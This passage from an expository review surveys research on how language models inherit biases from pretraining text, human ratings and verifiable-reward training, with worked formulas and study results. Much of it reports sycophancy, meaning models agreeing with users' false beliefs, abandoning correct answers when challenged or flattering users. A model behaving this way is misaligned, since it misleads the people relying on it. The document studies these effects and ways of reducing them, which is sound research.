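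Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score. The average distance between models was 1.18 when they shared pretraining and 1.33 when they didn't, so even models with the same pretraining differed a great deal.

The study has other limits. Both models are small and old by current standards. The researchers tuned them with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Such light tuning might leave more of the original biases in place, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully tuned, which reduces this concern. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so an effect attributed to pretraining may not come from human text. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so it did not test the effect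 of human ratings.

The two studies are compatible if pretraining largely determines which biases a model is prone to and instruction tuning makes those biases visible by teaching the model to answer the question.

### How ratings pass on a bias

The reward model in RLHF usually learns from raters' choices between two replies to the same request. Most developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

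P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance of either choice. The fitting procedure looks for rewards that match the raters' choices as closely as possible, whether or not the preferred replies are true.

We can apply this to the question that 70% of writers get wrong. Suppose the reward is 0.6 for the popular error and 0.4 for the truth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that raters chose the error in just 55% of comparisons. With β = 0.2, the formula for ideal training multiplies the odds of the error by

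exp((0.6 − 0.4) / 0.2) = 2.72

The odds of an error rise from 2.33 to 6.34, and the error rate from 70% to about 86%. Lowering β to 0.1, which lets the model move further from its starting point, raises the error rate to almost 95%. So a slight majority among raters can make a common error nearly universal. If the raters had favoured the truth by the same margin, the error rate would have fallen to 46% with β = 0.2.

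Purely random choices by raters would shrink the gap between the two rewards without reversing it. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' inconsistency was biased in particular directions in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

### When raters reward agreement

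Sycophancy is the bias that researchers most often blame on ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this explanation holds. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it. Ideal training changes this share by

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over the correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies. Sycophancy grows if m₁ is larger than m₀. Because the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can make m₁ larger than m₀ even if agreeing replies have a lower average reward.

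Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes the model's behavior little when the model is already nearly certain. In the example above, p is 0.7 and the formula gives the same rise of 16 percentage points. If the model had agreed with the error only 1% of the time, the same rewards would have raised that to 2.7%.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. If the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person is sure to share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

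They did test whether reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score for 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had an instruction-tuned model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the rewards favoured agreement and less common on the rest.

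Ratings can therefore cause sycophancy, but for most of these prompts they worked against it. An RLHF-trained version of the model was still more sycophantic overall than the instruction-tuned version.

### Following sycophancy through training

Human ratings cannot fully explain sycophancy if models show it before anyone collects the ratings. Two studies from October 2026 tested open models for sycophancy at successive stages of training.

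Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and separately measured two quantities that most tests combine. A model's lead is the difference in log-probability between its own answer and the suggested one, and the push is how much the sentence reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 may switch a model with a lead of 1 but cannot switch one with a lead of 3.

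Post-training made the leads two to twenty times larger. As a result, tuned models changed their answers less often than pretrained ones, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much.

Human ratings cannot have created the models' ranking of speakers, because the pretrained models already gave more weight to some speakers than to others. For example, a professor's claim swayed them more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons between sentences for each model family and dataset, and the direction was the same in the pretrained and released models in 196 of 200 cases.

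The models may not have copied all of this deference from people. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement. A model would behave this way if it had learned that recently mentioned words tend to recur, so part of the effect may come from the prediction objective.

The tendency to give up an answer when challenged, by contrast, appeared mostly after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pretrained models kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In the Tülu-3 family, the tendency was strongest right after instruction tuning, and the next stage, which trains on preferences between replies, reduced it. In OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. The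 example replies used in instruction tuning can therefore make a model back down before any preference training. Queen and Zou found that the newest commercial models rarely back down, so developers can evidently train the tendency away.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested many more models, with 741 checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) from 30 lineages in 10 model families. A lineage is the path from early pretraining to one released model. They used moral questions and wrote the model's first verdict themselves. In one question, the user has put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. The verdict written for the model is that this was wrong, and the user then says they are fairly confident it was acceptable. Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after a remark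 like this than after a neutral one.

In most lineages, models yielded to the user before post-training began, but the behaviour appeared at different times. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra rate of changed verdicts jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after the developers added instruction-style examples late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, it rose from 10 to 27 points during instruction tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint. Post-training as a whole typically raised or lowered the rate by about 11 points, depending on the lineage.

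Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions led a model to yield to pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, predicting these questions from the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for how the model answered without pressure. Predicting them from a different model trained from the same pretrained base removed only 19%.

The two studies disagree about whether pretrained models back down when challenged, possibly because Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the models had chosen, whereas Huang and Cai challenged verdicts that the models might never have given. But both studies find that much sycophancy predates preference training. They also show that the influence of human text has become harder to separate from that of human ratings. Developers now include instruction-style examples in pretraining, and models trained on human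 ratings may have written some of them.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested more directly whether models seek approval. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic factual questions with a user's wrong suggestion, and told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The suggestion had about the same effect in both cases. The models also followed claims from experts and reference works more often than claims from the user, although they followed the user's claims more often than those of a neutral third party.

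For factual questions, then, sycophancy seems to come mostly from giving too much weight to claims in the prompt. This explains flattery less well. A user who says they love their own poem gives the model little evidence of its quality, so if the model praises the poem, a more plausible cause is a learned habit of pleasing people.

### Are newer models more sycophantic?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. The messages were about 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, and showed which way the user was leaning. The share of the models' arguments that supported the user's leaning showed no clear trend from older to newer models. If each new round of ratings added to sycophancy, that share should have risen.

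They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made such decisions, some after talking to a chatbot. On average, 62% of the standard chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the figure was 77%, and people found that version less useful and less enjoyable. This suggests that people don't always reward more agreement, though they may still prefer the current amount to less. The standard chatbot also moved people's choices away from their initial leaning, by 0.22 standard deviations for the two sides combined, probably because it still raised points they had overlooked.

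The lack of a trend is consistent with Queen and Zou's finding that praise increasingly follows what the user likes, because a model can flatter a user more while offering the same mix of arguments. Ratings may also still push models towards agreement while developers now correct for it.

### Length and familiar phrasing

Raters also tend to choose longer replies. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer replies are over-represented among the preferred ones in training data, and models trained on such data learn to write longer replies. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer reply can contain more useful information.

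*One Bias After Another* (2026) isolates the unreasonable part of the preference for length by using maths problems, where padding adds nothing to a correct answer. An older reward model gave higher scores to wordier answers, while some of the best recent ones overcorrect and penalise them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of removing the length bias made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall, and more than doubled their failures on requests where people wanted a long reply. It also argues that correcting one bias can push training towards others, because features such as length and agreement tend to occur together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) proposes adding training comparisons in which the reply with the unwanted feature loses.

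Familiar wording has an advantage as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters favour text that sounds typical, and argue that this is a major reason why models' output becomes less varied after post-training. We can see how from the formula. Suppose that raters have no view on which answer is true, but that a familiar answer earns a bonus of α log p_old, where p_old is its probability under the starting model. Then

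p_new ∝ p_old × exp(α log p_old / β) = p_old^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. With α = β, it matches a temperature of 0.5, which raises the error rate from 70% to about 84%. Raters who prefer familiar-sounding answers can therefore strengthen a common misconception without believing it.

Reward models also favour common words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that all ten reward models it tested scored common words higher than rare ones on one prompt, and seven did so even on a negatively worded prompt. The preference may come from human raters, but developers often build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it could also come from the pretraining text.

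### Correcting for biased raters

One remedy is to give less weight to comparisons that a bias has probably influenced. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the difference in rewards in the Bradley–Terry model by a weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where D is another language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The numbers θ and k set where the weight starts to fall and how steeply. When w is close to zero, the model expects a near-even choice whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has little influence on them.

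They tested this on data from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, with simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42% of the time before training on the ratings, about 2% after ordinary training on them, and 68% after training with the weights.

The method depends on the judge model that estimates D. Every bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The four on which it was close to guessing improved by one point at most. Real raters are also likely to have subtler biases than simulated ones. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since a program overrules what people said they preferred. Overruling them is easier to defend for the Linda problem, which has a right answer, than for someone's attitude to risk.

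For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the 70/30 example this comes to 0.2, which cancels the raters' preference but leaves the 70% error rate that the model copied from text. To apply the penalty, developers would need a reliable way to detect when a user's belief is false and when a reply agrees with it.

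Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models to keep correct answers when a user objects without giving a reason, then checked whether the models still corrected wrong answers when shown good evidence. In one fact-checking test, the training made Llama-3.1-8B accept unsupported objections 33 percentage points less often, but it also accepted valid corrections about 50 points less often. Training on both skills at once helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two did not improve together.

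Larger models show a similar trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy made the models agree with users' mistakes less often, but also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

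## How can a reward for correct answers remove a copied error?

Human raters may share a common misconception, but a verifier does not reward an answer for being popular. Rewarding verified answers can therefore undo an error the model copied from its training text. This works only if the model gives the correct answer at least occasionally and the verifier marks it correct.

### Eight attempts at one question

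The usual method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto algorithm for RLVR. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break it into four steps. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each one a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then turns each reward r_i into an advantage

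A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Finally, the program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model gives eight answers to the question that 70% of writers get wrong, and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training therefore makes the error less likely, even though it is three times as common in the group as the right answer. However, the advantage applies to the whole answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets as much credit as sound reasoning.

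In the formula for ideal training, a reward of 1 for the truth and 0 for the error, with β = 0.2, multiplies the odds of the truth by exp(1/0.2), or about 148. The odds rise from 0.43 to 64, which raises the probability of the truth from 30% to about 98%. With β = 1, which keeps the model much closer to its starting point, that probability would reach only 54%.

### The correct answer has to appear

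The formula covers every possible answer, but GRPO learns only from the answers in the group. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. If the model starts out giving the correct answer 0.1% of the time, that probability is 0.8%.

The model learns nothing from a group with no correct answer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* that every reward in such a group is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. Ideal training would raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.1% to 13%, but a real run that visits the question 20 times, with eight attempts each time, has only a 15% chance of producing the correct answer at all. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every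 answer is correct, but by then it has little left to learn about that question.

A reward for correct answers can correct a bias even when every observed response shows it. Jev chose the wrong answer in all 500 responses to the adapted Linda problem, yet in one version it gave the correct answer a probability of 3%. If a model sampled its answers with that probability, 22% of groups of eight would contain at least one correct answer. Correct answers are more common for well-known myths, since the models that Koopman and Zuccon tested already rejected most of them. They are rarer when nearly all writers make the same error without noticing.

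### Can training find answers beyond the starting model's reach?

Whether RLVR can give a model answers that it could not have found before is a matter of dispute. Researchers usually measure a model's reach by pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem with a success rate of 0.1% therefore has a 23% chance of counting as solved after 256 attempts, and a 64% chance after 1,024.

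Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

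Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that the models had solved. The starting model had solved 25 of these problems and had given at least one valid argument for 24 of them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Researchers often call this sharpening.

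Lowering the sampling temperature would not have the same effect as RLVR. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. RLVR raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while sampling whole answers from the starting model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability brought no consistent gain. In the 70/30 example, that sampling method would raise the probability of the error from 70% to 97%, whereas a verifier adds information about which answers are right.

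The researchers recovered 90.5% of the gain by changing only about 4% of the starting model's tokens. They let it write the answer, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did in this test, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

The best-known opposing claim comes from ProRL, a project by Liu and colleagues. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe it as much longer training with a KL penalty and periodic resets. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the starting model did not reach, with the largest gains where the starting model had struggled. Tu and colleagues add that the conclusion can depend on the measure. RLVR often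 looks better if a solution must contain valid reasoning as well as the right answer, and worse if the starting model gets as many attempts as the trained one.

A model may also learn to solve new problems while its pass@k falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a model with one success in eight attempts will almost certainly solve the problem within 256. More training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell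 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Because they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, the model could learn to avoid its usual mistakes without a correct answer to copy. This approach could also help against a popular misconception, though making one false answer less likely also makes other false answers more likely. A related method that concentrates on problems with few or no successes solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 within 256 attempts. The starting model solved 16 and ordinary GRPO 14, so the differences amount to only a few problems.

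Another remedy is to bring in solutions from outside. Cai and colleagues had a teacher write worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, trained the model to imitate them, and then continued with GRPO. Over three such rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. These gains show that a little imitation can give the reward correct solutions to reinforce, but not that the reward alone would have found them.

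Larger scale has not settled the question. When *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RLVR to a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. The paper still treats knowledge from pretraining as an upper limit. Two smaller studies from November 2026 argue for sharpening, although their results for many attempts differ in direction. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, while in *What Broke & Why* (2026), pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

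Part of the disagreement is about words. A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, so an "unreachable" answer is one too rare to appear in the number of attempts researchers can run. If training raises its probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, perhaps through practice on related problems, we could call the result either discovery or sharpening. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary RLVR does let a model solve some problems early in training that it practically couldn't before, but mostly makes it more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. This greater reliability is enough to correct a misconception if the model already gets the question right some of the time.

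### The verifier as evidence

In human populations, a better but harder method spread only where people could see how well others had done. RLVR resembles this payoff-based selection closely enough to share some of its mathematics. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO behaves much like the replicator equation, a standard description of natural selection:

dp_i/dt = p_i × (f_i − f̄)

Here p_i is the share of answers of type i, f_i is their fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. The left side is the rate at which the share changes. In GRPO, the average advantage of a type of answer serves as its fitness, so types that do better than average gain share from the rest.

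The formula for ideal training also has the same form as Bayes' rule. The starting probability corresponds to the prior, and exp(r/β) to the probability of the evidence. With β = 0.2, one verdict from the verifier counts 148 to 1 in favour of the correct answer. In the village, seeing one person eat the berry counted 9 to 1, so a verdict is equivalent to slightly more than two such observations. The villagers who only heard anecdotes had no evidence of this kind.

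But a Bayesian would weight a verdict according to how often the verifier is wrong, while in RLVR the weight depends on the β that developers choose. Suppose the verifier misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A Bayesian who gave the true answer a 30% probability would raise it to 79% after one verdict in its favour. The formula with β = 0.2 gives 96%, and without a KL penalty training would keep pushing the probability towards 100%.

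GRPO also differs from Bayesian updating in what happens after a wrong answer. A Bayesian who knows that one of two answers must be right, and learns that the first is wrong, will believe the second even without ever having proposed it. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are copies of the first, the model doesn't change. GRPO is also very slow when correct answers are rare. In the simplified model by Rad and colleagues, an error share of 99.9% initially falls about 3,000 times more slowly than one of 70%.

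Selection among people also has the advantage that different people bring different methods, as the few who discovered gnome sort did. In ordinary RLVR, every attempt comes from the same model unless developers add a teacher, as Cai and colleagues did.

GRPO can even favour the most common of several equally correct answers, whereas the ideal formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, which omits the KL penalty, the correct answer that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. This is closer to conformist copying than to selection by results. If a biased shortcut and a sound method both answer the training questions correctly, the verifier cannot distinguish them, and the more common one may displace the other. The external check used by Ren and colleagues left their planted bias in place for the same reason.

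### When the verifier is wrong

Real verifiers make mistakes. A program may pass a short list of tests and fail on an unusual input, or a checker may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Rad and colleagues summarise a verifier's quality on a given question as

J = TPR − FPR

where TPR is the share of correct answers that it accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6.

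In their model of GRPO, the error's share shrinks towards zero if J is positive and doesn't change systematically if J is zero. If J is negative, the error takes over. Noise that leaves J above zero slows learning, sometimes by a lot, but doesn't change the final result. With a perfect verifier, ten times as much training eventually cuts the remaining errors about a hundredfold, compared with only about tenfold if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers.

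The researchers tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the rewards. Accuracy on new problems improved when J was above zero and fell when it was below. The reward errors were random and occurred at rates the researchers had set, which is the easiest case for the theory.

A shared misconception is more dangerous because it can get into the answer key. If the key lists the popular error as the solution, the verifier accepts every wrong answer to that question and rejects every right one, so J is −1. Ideal training with β = 0.2 would raise the error from 70% to 99.7%. A verifier that is correct on 95% of questions can have a high average J and still reinforce misconceptions on the other 5%. Rad and colleagues warn that when language models supply the rewards, their mistakes may be systematic. The judge may have learned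 the same misconception as the model being trained, from the same kind of text.

### Teaching a model to ignore a misleading cue

A model that can give the right answer may still abandon it if the prompt includes a claim that most people disagree. Majority opinion is often right, so training can reward a model for following it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this incentive with a method they call Epistemic Independence Training, described in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. They presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Treat Bias as Noise*.

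They took difficult exam questions and added claims such as "90% of people choose" a particular answer. The claim supported the correct answer in half of the questions and a wrong one in the other half, so a model that always followed the majority would be right only half the time. If the majority had been right in 90% of cases, following it would have beaten the 77% that their main model scored unaided in later tests, and a reward for correct answers would have taught the model to conform.

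The researchers trained the models with GRPO on 4,637 questions about mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. They rewarded correct answers and writing out reasoning in a fixed format. When the majority was wrong, they added a bonus for resisting it and a penalty for following it. When the majority was right, they gave no bonus for agreeing but penalized wrong answers.

The tests used 432 questions from other subjects, each with one correct and one wrong option. Without cues, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, rose from 77.0% to 84.4%. The table shows its accuracy with cues. Of these cues, only the majority claims appeared in its training. The position cue "favours" the correct answer if that answer comes first.

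| Cue | Before, favours correct answer | Before, favours wrong answer | After, favours correct answer | After, favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | 83.8% | 70.1% | 91.9% | 83.3% |
| Claimed authority | 82.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% | 75.6% |
| Irrelevant information | 78.8% | 45.9% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Position in the list | 93.2% | 47.7% | 90.4% | 40.9% |

With a misleading majority, the trained model also beat untrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which scored 72.5% and 75.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that resistance transfers to other cues in a prompt's wording but not to the order of the options.

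The figures support this only in part. We can measure a cue's pull by subtracting the model's accuracy when the cue favours a wrong answer from its accuracy when the cue favours the correct one. For majority opinion, the difference shrank from 13.7 to 8.6 percentage points. For irrelevant information, it fell from 32.9 points to −7.5, so the pull disappeared and may have reversed. But for claimed authority, it grew from 9.4 to 12.3 points. The model did better when the claimed authority was wrong mainly because it had become better at the questions in general.

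The results for different rewards matter more for RLVR as a whole. Rewarding accuracy alone left the model no more resistant to the cues than before training, which is surprising because following a useless cue already lowers accuracy. The training was short, though, and more of it might have helped. Training only with misleading majorities made the model more likely to keep its answer when the majority was wrong, but less likely to keep it when the majority was right, because the model had learned to distrust majorities rather than ignore them.

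They also trained models to imitate written examples of resisting the majority. In a sample of 50 responses, 89% contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant knowledge of the subject. After the reinforcement learning, 87% used such knowledge. Imitation cut a smaller model's accuracy on questions without cues from 84.3% to 52.1%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, however, imitation worked nearly as well as the new method against misleading majorities, with 80.5% accuracy. The order of the options also no longer affected that model's accuracy.

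### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Imitation can also reduce human-like errors if the teacher does not share them. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* with a simulated flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant had to infer the user's preferences from these choices.

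An ideal assistant can do this with Bayes' rule. It starts with all 624 possible sets of preferences equally likely and updates their probabilities after each choice. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. People improved from 39% to 47%, while Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Without special training, models take shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

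The researchers trained copies of three models to imitate one of two teachers. One teacher knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The other was the ideal Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | All-knowing teacher | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
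| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian teacher was better than the all-knowing one, even though it made mistakes. A likely reason is that its recommendations depended only on information the model also had. The all-knowing teacher's first recommendation reflects preferences the user has not yet revealed, so the model cannot learn how to arrive at it. The Bayesian teacher's wrong guesses show what a reasonable assistant should conclude from limited evidence.

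Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the internal activity of the trained versions of Gemma. The version with the Bayesian teacher matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version with the all-knowing teacher. The Bayesian-taught version's internal activity also contained a more accurate estimate of the user's preferences. When the researchers transferred this estimate into the other version, its recommendations improved but were still not as good. The Bayesian teacher had therefore improved both the model's beliefs and its use of them.

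This kind of training needs a task simple enough for a program to calculate the ideal answer, but the skill carried over to tasks the models were not trained on. Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels rose from 37% to 66%. In a shopping task with real products, where the ideal answer is hard to calculate, it rose from 54% to 73%.

The benefit was less clear when real people chose the flights. The original models did well after a single round, probably because many people prefer cheap flights, but did not improve after that. The models with the Bayesian teacher kept improving, though not all of them ended up doing better than the originals. People's choices did not always match their stated preferences, which limited how well any assistant could do.

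## Does training on checkable problems reduce bias in other judgments?

A verifier can correct a copied error only on questions it can check, which are mostly about mathematics and programming. People also ask models to set budgets, assess job candidates and judge risks, tasks that usually have no answer key. Training on checkable problems might still make a model less biased in these judgments.

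Most studies of this question compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. Reasoning models are trained differently, but they also write out intermediate steps before they answer, so any difference in bias could come from the training or from the extra steps.

### Choices between gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between simple gambles. One pair offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so someone who cares only about the average payoff should take it. Each pair also appeared as losses. The researchers varied the order of the options, the explanation they asked for, and whether they stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model was given 324 questions, all built from only three pairs.

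The study compared each model's choices with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for four commercial models that the study classed as conversational. Changing the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

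People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the ideal, partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people depart from it most. None of the commercial models closely resembled people, and the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. This suggests that the conversational models' departures from the ideal were mostly not copies of human ones.

The conversational models also seemed more sensitive than people to whether a gamble involved gains or losses. However, the measure counts a chooser as consistent if their choice flips between the two. The ideal chooser gambles to win the 5,000 but accepts a certain loss of 3,500. People typically do the reverse in both cases, which the measure scores as equally consistent, so it cannot show that people were free of the usual bias.

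To see what training contributes, Ge and colleagues compared open models with their reasoning counterparts. They described each model's choices with the formula

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d × (u_A − u_B)))

where u_A and u_B are the values that the model seems to place on the two gambles, and d measures how reliably it picks the one it values more. If we scale the payoffs so that the largest is 1, the average payoffs in the example differ by 0.1. A chooser who values gambles at their average payoff would then take the better one 69% of the time with d = 8, and practically always with d = 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed.

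| Model pair | d with stated probabilities, ordinary → reasoning | d with past payoffs, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 1,000 | 19 → 7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48 → 1,000 | 17 → 913 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 220 → 1,000 | 4.8 → 702 |

The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B also weighted stated probabilities almost exactly as given, while the ordinary version distorted them heavily. But the mathematical version was no longer more reliable when it had to work out the odds from past payoffs. When the odds had to be worked out this way, people moved closer to the ideal, while all the commercial models moved away from it, though the reasoning models did so less than the others.

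The full version of the formula includes a parameter for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Its value was extremely high for several reasoning models, but this does not show loss aversion because no gamble combined gains with losses. In a choice between losses, the parameter multiplied the values of both options, so a high value could only make the choice more decisive.

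### Consistent preferences and induced emotions

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models' preferences satisfy four axioms of rational choice:

- Completeness: the model can compare any two options, and their order makes no difference.
- Transitivity: a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: as the chance of the better prize in a lottery rises, the model switches from a sure amount to the lottery once and does not switch back.
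- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which one the model prefers.

Models that wrote out their reasoning satisfied these axioms more often than models that did not, across families and sizes. In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, which made the questions arithmetic problems with a right answer. But thinking models also tended to maximise average payoff without that instruction. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply to a gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount. Without thinking, models' choices often barely depended on the difference between the two amounts.

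Other departures from the norm remained. When offered a prize for drawing a red ball, most models nearly always chose an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with an unknown mix, a much stronger preference than people typically show. People usually ask more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, but Qwen3-4B asked less. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may have taught it fair pricing. Qwen3-4B also required less compensation for longer delays, although the larger Qwen3-8B did not.

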